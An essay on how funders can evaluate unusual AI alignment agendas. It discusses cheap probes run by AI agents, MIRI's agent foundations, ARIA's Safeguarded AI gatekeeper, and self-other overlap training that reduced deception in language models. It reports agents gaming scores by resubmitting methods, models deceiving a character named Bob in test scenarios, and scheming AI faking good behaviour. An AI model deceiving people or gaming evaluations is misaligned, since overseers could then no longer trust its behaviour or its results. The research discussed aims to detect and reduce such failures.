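
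This last possibility means that a funder can't rule out an agenda just because it would take people ten years. If an alignment agenda's main question can be stated as precisely as a mathematical conjecture, AI may do most of the remaining work quickly. A long timeline is a bigger problem for agendas that depend on slow physical or social steps, because AI cannot do much to shorten a five-year study of how children develop social instincts, or the training of a new generation of specialists. Using brain implants to make alignment researchers smarter, another idea on AE Studio's early list, would need surgery and years of trials.

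The staged illustration shows roughly how much delay matters. Suppose the 3% agenda needs five years, and the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that this will be too late. Its chance of being useful falls to 1.2%, the break-even point with ordinary work. If the funder is 90% sure it will be too late, the chance falls to 0.3%, well below break-even.

If the forecasts are wrong, slow agendas regain much of their value. The forecasts could also be right about the technology but wrong about the date, because governments or companies might slow development, as Lifland and colleagues want. In either case, a funder who had stopped all slow work in 2026 might find that the few people who understood it had left. Neural network research survived its unpopular years partly because a small Canadian programme supported the people still doing it. Keeping a three-person group going costs little compared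 with large funders' budgets, so it seems a sensible precaution even for someone who expects 2027 to be decisive.

The forecasts moved by more than a year between August and November, so it doesn't make sense to set a ten-year schedule in 2026. The funder can schedule the second decision for six or nine months after the first grant, and then look at the latest forecasts and the results of the probe.

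### What AI agents can test cheaply

AI agents could make a first probe much cheaper than $100,000. The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

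For each kind of failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the model on several safety tests. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

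The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

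The part with the human ideas is more useful to a grantmaker than the contest. The researchers implemented each written idea faithfully and trained the model three times with different random starting points. In separate runs, they gave an agent one human idea to implement, measure and then try to improve. A funder could do the same with an applicant's proposal. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At the agent's rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the computing for training.

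If such a probe cost $10,000 in total and were as accurate as the one in the illustration, the return on the 3% agenda would rise from 8.1 to 10.6. The 1% agenda would return 3.7, slightly more than the 3.6 from ordinary work with the same probe. Cheaper testing therefore makes it reasonable to look at stranger ideas.

It is less clear that the agents should choose the ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same family of techniques. The agents seem to have followed whatever dominated the literature. When Chen and colleagues added an AI judge that accepted only novel methods, the winning methods became much more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the main tests. In a separate automated audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power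 seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two cases are weak evidence in either direction, but people rarely ask for strangeness and then measure the results.

Strange ideas from AI have done worse in other areas of computer science. In *IdeaTaste*, experts who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, and judged them to be weaker directions rather than missed opportunities. In the test by Baig and colleagues, even the best model often disagreed with researchers about which safety proposal was better. For now, it seems safer to have people choose unusual ideas and agents test them.

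A funder also has to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by luck. People can do this too, and it makes a probe's result unreliable. If a bad project has a 20% chance of passing a single try, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. The grant agreement should therefore fix the number of attempts, and someone other than the applicant should run the final test.

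### Agendas that agents can't test

All of this depends on a test that measures the right thing. The ten failures in the study already had public benchmarks, and a trained model could show an improvement after half an hour. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, and that others may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days.

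*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why faster agents don't solve this. Some research tasks are crisp, meaning experts can agree whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof. Others are fuzzy, and human judgment is systematically wrong on some of them, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies for a much more capable one. If people train an agent to produce research they approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they don't notice.

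An agent can check the proofs in the learning-theoretic agenda, but not whether the agenda defines an aligned agent in the way people need. It can compare a theory of human social instincts with published brain research, but it can't run the missing experiments. It can also test a method for overseeing superhuman AI on small models, which leaves open whether the method would still work when the AI knows more than its overseers. In each case, the cheap work may succeed while the agenda's main assumption remains untested.

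Bowkis and colleagues also warn that AI systems which share training data can make the same mistakes. If a funder uses one model to test 100 strange ideas and the model has a blind spot, it may reject every idea that falls within it. Using models from different companies would help a little, but they are trained on much of the same literature. The funder should also have people repeat some of the tests, including a few where the idea failed.

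Cheap probes could make the untestable agendas more neglected. In the illustration, a 3% agenda returns 10.6 units per $1 million with a $10,000 probe and 3 without one, so a funder who maximizes this return will put nearly everything into ideas that agents can test. But being easy to test doesn't make an idea more likely to solve the problem, and AI companies can run the same tests. A philanthropic funder could therefore keep a separate budget for agendas that agents can't test. The first grant from that budget might pay for one fully worked toy case. Before the work starts, two specialists who disagree about the agenda would agree on what would count as a failure.

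## Following a funded agenda and deciding when to stop

Three unusual alignment agendas can be traced through public records from the funder's decision to the results so far. They are the mathematical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the British government's Safeguarded AI programme, and AE Studio's work on "self-other overlap".

### MIRI's theory of ideal reasoning

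MIRI's main research programme, which it called agent foundations, aimed to work out what good reasoning would be for a machine, so that later designers could build systems they understood. Most AI researchers instead build a system first and then study how it behaves.

One problem on MIRI's agenda was what to believe about mathematics that nobody has had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory works well for dice and weather, but it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of the facts. One in ten seems a sensible probability that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7, yet under the standard theory the probability is already either 0 or 1, even though no computer can work out which. MIRI called this problem logical uncertainty. Another problem was how a program could reason reliably about programs like itself.

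In 2016, MIRI told donors that it thought people could align only a small fraction of the many possible smarter-than-human AI designs, and that developers were unlikely to find one of these unless they understood in principle how their systems reasoned. It had also set itself the goal of a "fully naturalized AIXI by 2020". AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, but it needs unlimited computing power and treats the agent as standing outside the world. A naturalized version would be part of the world it reasons about.

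MIRI's methods, researchers and manner were all strange. It was outside mainstream academia, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. Few people had the background to judge the research.

Open Philanthropy therefore put a lot of effort into its 2016 review. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months, four on logical uncertainty and one on programs reasoning about themselves. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another new researcher might contribute. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) split four of the papers between them, with two advisers reading each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate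 student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safe AI.

MIRI considered the fifth result, on logical induction, more impressive than its older work. It got no outside review because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Dewey and Christiano heard it in person and reviewed it themselves.

Reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for one paper. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

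MIRI could have used $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 for one year, and thought it could have defended any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. It gave the money because it wasn't sure of its own verdict, wanted more variety in a small field, and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early. The five results had little to do with the decision. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers, but in the medical grant competition the experts closest to the topic gave the lowest scores. Christiano may have been more optimistic because he understood the work better, but he had also collaborated with MIRI.

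### A prediction that made the review hard to read

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were little evidence of whether it had.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of bad agendas of this kind get an unfavorable review, and so do 85% of good ones. If an agenda starts with a 10% chance of being good, an unfavorable review lowers that only to 9%. A favorable review would be far more informative, raising the chance to 25%, because 15% of good agendas get one but only 5% of bad ones do.

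MIRI made its prediction beforehand, which is more honest than finding an excuse afterwards, but this still left Open Philanthropy without a test that MIRI could fail. A funder who hears such a prediction should ask the applicant what reviewers would see if the work were going well, and by when. The AIXI goal could have served as a starting point, but Open Philanthropy set much looser conditions for renewal. After two years, it would want a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine-learning work, or some other new benefit.

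In the comments on MIRI's appeal to donors, a MIRI employee noted that Open Philanthropy's review had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was written with academic publication in mind. One critic still doubted that experts would need so much explanation, especially since several of the people involved at Open Philanthropy had worked with MIRI before. He also found little sign of good research in proxies such as academic endorsements and industry involvement. He lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that the next review of MIRI's research would be no more favourable.

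In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its budget. It increased the grant so soon mainly because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Logical induction, which MIRI had published by then, treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Open Philanthropy now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research might prove extremely valuable, though its advisers were still sceptical on balance.

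With the invented numbers above, one enthusiastic review deserves that sort of weight only if the funder hasn't asked many people. If ten reviewers read the work independently, at least one would be impressed by about 80% of good agendas and 40% of bad ones, so the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2. A funder that acts on a champion's opinion should record how many other people it asked.

### What happened to the money and to the agenda

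The 2017 grant was for general support, so MIRI could choose how to spend it. The enthusiastic review had been about logical induction, but from 2017 MIRI's main effort went into a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. In December 2020, shortly after the three years ended, MIRI announced that this push had "largely failed", meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main focus. MIRI (2024) repeats that statement. MIRI had kept most of the work private for fear of speeding up AI, so other researchers could learn little from the failure.

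The failed push was separate from agent foundations. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both on a smaller scale, and the agent foundations team stayed the same size.

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile made another grant, which came to $2.65 million over two years after a top-up in November 2019. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments. In its published explanation, Open Philanthropy refers to the earlier pros and cons and doesn't mention a new test of the research.

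In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thinks alignment research is very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction, and wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One staff member disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The change shows that MIRI lost hope of the research being done in time, but it doesn't show that any of the mathematics was wrong.

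Opinions of agent foundations still differ. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, considers it a clear success whose ideas have become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The same person thinks the big research push was a good bet, though it produced essentially nothing. MIRI's 2024 update is more pessimistic and reports little progress anywhere in the field, including at MIRI, compared with what is needed.

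The five results from 2016, which received very mixed reviews, included a draft by Vanessa Kosoy, who now leads the learning-theoretic agenda. So at least one of the researchers whose work divided the reviewers is still active ten years later and has convinced other funders. That is an encouraging sign, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the work. Logical induction can fairly be called fruitful because it answered a question that MIRI had posed in advance, but it is much harder to name an AI system that it has made safer.

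The advisers' warning about deep learning looks more justified now than it did in 2016. Deep learning has produced today's AI systems, and the AI Futures Project expects AI that outperforms the best human researchers in 2027, 11 years after the review. If that forecast is right, this is the situation in which the advisers thought agent foundations was least likely to help.

### Safeguarded AI and its gatekeeper

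The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, wanted to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. ARIA knew this was strange, and explained that very little research had gone into such guarantees because people considered them impossible or impractical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million.

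The original plan, from early 2024, centred on a "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes this as an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They specify what must not happen, for instance by setting an upper limit on how much the AI may add to the probability of a blackout.
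3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, together with a certificate, which is evidence that the proposal meets the specification.
4. A small program that people trust checks the certificate, and the AI may act only if the check succeeds.

The scheme depends on certificates being much easier to check than to find. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current thesis, gives the Lyapunov function as the standard example. If a hypothetical controller shrinks any error *x* in the grid's frequency by a tenth every second, then the Lyapunov function *x*² falls to 0.81*x*² after one second. Because *x*² keeps shrinking, the error can't grow out of control, and anyone can check this in one line. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a large grid run by a neural network, but an AI might find one that a simple program can check.

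The first step is the weak point, because a proof about a model of the grid applies to the real grid only as far as the model is accurate. If the model leaves out ice storms, a storm could bring down the lines even though the proof is valid.

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. After early feedback, it moved the first call for applications forward so that people with practical problems could influence the tools sooner. The archived call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* offered £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning stage. Up to five teams would first get three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. ARIA expected the winner to be based in Britain and to have a diverse board oversee how it released its technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was to support it as scientific director.

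### Why ARIA cancelled a stage

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why that stage would not go ahead. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements were consistent with this. He now expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the abilities he had planned to develop with the £18 million.

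Applications for the second phase were about to close, and Dalrymple thought he would probably choose none of them. He hadn't considered that ARIA could abandon the selection until its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive then agreed in a single call.

That is quick for a public agency, and it probably saved ARIA from spending most of the £18 million on something that would soon be available anyway. It also shows how easily a planned stage can continue by default, since Dalrymple already had the evidence and the doubts, but a colleague had to suggest stopping.

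Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, took over as director. ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems such as power grids, but let the existing projects finish. In its revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and made cybersecurity the first application area. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove properties of real software and hardware. The programme ends in 2027.

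Most of the assumptions that changed weren't about whether the idea works:

| What ARIA assumed in 2024 | What it concluded by 2026 | What this tells us |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated team would have to train AI for this work | Commercial models would soon have many of the abilities | The timing was wrong, and the idea may be easier to carry out |
| Dangerous AI might not become openly available | This was false | A safe way to use AI helps less when people can go around it |
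| Successful demonstrations could lead to agreement that powerful AI needs gatekeepers | International agreement in time had become less likely | The route from a working tool to a safer world was weaker |
| Experts could model messy physical systems well enough to guarantee safety | No verdict yet | This is the central technical question |

The third row does count against the agenda, because a gatekeeper can't restrain the most dangerous systems if developers don't have to use it. But that is a political failure, and better mathematics wouldn't have prevented it.

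The fourth row matters most, and the new plan may not settle it. Code has an exact definition, which makes software one of the easiest things to model. Verification had also worked on software before, on a small scale. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The open question in cybersecurity is whether AI can reduce the effort of such proofs enough to make them practical for large systems. If the eight projects succeed, the result will be useful, but it will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital or an economy.

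Some of the older projects may provide better evidence on that. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes these people described. To test the original idea, a funder could compare the models with records from a later year and count the events that the models had ruled out.

ARIA has built decision points into its funding. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes £14.2 million of tooling grants that last 27 or 30 months, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The cybersecurity projects run in eight-week sprints, which ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents as a way to keep adjusting their ambitions. Frequent adjustment makes sense when the technology moves this fast, but it also makes failure hard to recognise, because a team can replace a target it is about to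 miss. ARIA could publish each new target alongside the original, with the reason for the change.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio funds overlooked research with profits from its consulting business, and its work on self-other overlap also had a grant from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit. According to the institute, the lead researcher, Marc Carauleanu, had already studied deception in AI as a research fellow and, with money from two other funders, the relevance of cognitive science to alignment.

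In July 2024, AE Studio's *Self-Other Overlap* proposed training AI systems so that their internal activity is similar when they reason about themselves and about others. The idea comes from research on empathy. Some neuroscientists think people feel for others partly because the brain represents another person's pain much as it represents its own. Studies have found more of this overlap in extreme altruists and less in people with psychopathic traits.

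Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried this on language models. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model itself plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it and the model suggests a room to Bob. They ran the model on both prompts, recorded the activity at one layer, and adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference:

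$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of values recorded. If the layer had only two values, 2 and 1 for the first prompt and 4 and 1 for the second, the loss would be (4 + 0)/2 = 2. Training pushes the loss towards zero, in the hope that a model which would direct itself to the right room will then direct Bob there too.

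The main test gives the model the goal of stealing an expensive object and tells it which room the object is in. Bob asks where it is, and sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each of three models five times from different random starting points, and tested each version on 250 examples with new objects and rooms. They also tested a treasure hunt scenario and an escape room scenario. Before this training, the models deceived almost every time in both.

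| | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deception before training** | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| **After a request to be honest** | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| **After overlap training** | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| **Treasure hunt, after training** | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| **Escape room, after training** | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| **General ability before and after (out of 10)** | 7.26, 7.30 | 8.81, 8.40 | 8.96, 8.50 |

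These effects are large for about an hour of training on one GPU, and they carried over well to new stories in the two bigger models. The smallest model learned almost nothing that applied to the treasure hunt.

It is much less certain that overlap made the models honest. Carauleanu and colleagues didn't compare their method with ordinary training on honest answers, which might have worked just as well. In all these scenarios, the honest answer is the valuable object's location, so the models could have learned to name that location whatever the question. Having Bob ask where the cheap object is would be a simple test of this.

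The overlap measurements raise a similar doubt. In Gemma, deception fell by about 90 points, but the first measure of overlap, taken across the whole model, didn't change. The researchers then found an increase in a different set of layers. Those may be the right layers to measure, but the researchers chose them after seeing the first result.

The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports that deception in the same Mistral model fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, a starting rate more than 20 points higher. Asking for honesty did nothing here, but in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), a reminder that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced deception in 8 of 18 models playing a simple game.

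Critics also point out that an assistant has to distinguish itself from its user. If a user asks for a sandwich, the AI shouldn't make one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the trained models could still tell where Bob would look for an object that he and the model had seen in different places. Two of the models always could, and the largest was right 95% of the time. That is reassuring about simple confusion between self and other, but it doesn't show that a much more capable system would keep the trained habit once it began to reason about its own goals. Supporters reply that training internal activity is still more promising than rewarding good behaviour, because a scheming AI can fake good behaviour.

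Nobody outside this line of research seems to have replicated the results. In October 2026, LessWrong user WynnWillow (2026) asked in *WynnWillow's Shortform* whether there had been significant work on the idea since mid-2024. The reply listed several follow-ups and attributed them all to Carauleanu's continuing research. The latest is from August 2026. According to its title, the method reduces deception at scale but "generalization remains uneven". WynnWillow thought the field had underinvested in the idea. But the models are public and the training takes an hour, so outsiders could have tested it long ago, as they did with emergent misalignment. Either outsiders have objections they haven't published or hardly anyone has looked.

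Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, take inspiration from the idea but call it "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it depends on finding the right representations of self and other inside the model. They built a system that uses its own way of acting to recognise other agents. In a small grid world, it learned to imitate an agent heading for a corner and ignored a decoy that moved at random. This related work is at an early stage and doesn't test whether overlap training works.

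A funder could settle the main doubt cheaply by paying an independent group to compare overlap training with ordinary training on honest answers. The number of training runs would matter more than the number of questions. In the escape room, results for the five trained versions of Mistral had a standard deviation of 15 points. With five runs of each method, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 9 points. With twenty runs of each, that falls to about 5, so a real 10-point advantage would usually be detectable.

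The test should also include harder situations than Bob's, such as those in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), where AI agents had business reasons to deceive. Training for honesty reduced deception there only from 51% to 40%, and it is unclear whether overlap training would do better.

### Signs of progress

The best early sign of progress is that the team achieves a result it named in advance. Other good signs are that people the founders didn't recruit or pay use the work, and that an effect holds up in a harder comparison. For a theoretical agenda, a funder can ask whether its open questions have become more precise since the last grant.

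More funding is weak evidence that an agenda is making progress. Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI rose from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year just as MIRI turned to the research that it later said had largely failed. Papers and new staff are easy to count, but a group can publish and hire for years without testing its agenda's main assumption.

### When to stop

Whether to continue should depend on the cost of finishing, the remaining chance of success and what else the funder could buy, not on the money already spent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agenda needs another $400,000, that success would be worth 100 units of value, and that ordinary work returns 2 units per $1 million. Spending the $400,000 on ordinary work would return 0.8 units, so the agenda is worth finishing if its chance of success is above 0.8%.

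Now suppose the agenda starts with a 3% chance of being good and has a milestone every year. Good agendas reach each milestone half the time, and bad ones 10% of the time. One miss lowers the chance to 1.7%, a second to 0.95% and a third to 0.5%. If finishing would still cost $400,000 after each miss, the funder should stop after the third. Reaching the first milestone would have raised the chance to 13%.

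The rule works only if the milestone separates good agendas from bad ones. If the only evidence comes from reviewers like those in the MIRI illustration, 13 in a row would have to be unimpressed to push the chance below 0.8%.

Not every reason to stop involves a failed test, and the right response depends on the reason:

| What has happened | What the funder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A test that could have detected success finds none | Stop, and pay for the result to be written up | Overlap training does no better than ordinary honesty training |
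| Someone else will soon do the work anyway | Stop that part and move the money | ARIA's machine-learning stage |
| The team has lost hope | End the grant, and ask for an account of what went wrong | MIRI's push of 2017 to 2020 |
| The team wants to change direction | Review the new direction as a new proposal | MIRI after the review of logical induction |
| The work is sound but will probably come too late | Keep a small group going, or turn the problem over to AI | Parts of agent foundations |
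| Nobody can agree on a test | Pay only for designing one | MIRI's 2016 review |

A strict rule would have ended some good research. Neural network research would have missed many milestones before 2012 because the data and hardware it needed didn't exist. So when a team misses a target, the funder should ask whether the test was fair and whether a missing tool explains the result. If a missing tool does explain it, the team should name the tool, and the funder can cut the grant to a maintenance level until the tool arrives. A team that names a different missing tool after every failure is in the same position as the supporters of cold fusion.

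Before making the first payment, the funder should decide when to hold these reviews. They should include someone with no stake in the agenda, a role ARIA's technology chief filled more or less by accident. That person could usefully ask whether the funder would support the agenda today if it arrived as a new application.

### Why three cases give no success rate

Depending on how strictly we define success, none or two of these three agendas could count as successes. We can't infer from either figure how often strange agendas succeed. All three won funding, so the sample excludes strange proposals that funders declined. They also left better records than most small grants do. Two are unfinished, since the Safeguarded AI projects run until 2027 and nobody has done the decisive comparison for self-other overlap.

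Three agendas is also far too small a sample. Even if strange agendas succeeded 63% of the time, three chosen at random would all fail about one time in twenty.

A useful success rate would have to cover every strange agenda a funder supported over some period, along with ordinary ones from the same years for comparison. When making each grant, the funder would need to record how strange the reviewers found the agenda and what would count as success, because both are easy to misremember once the result is known.
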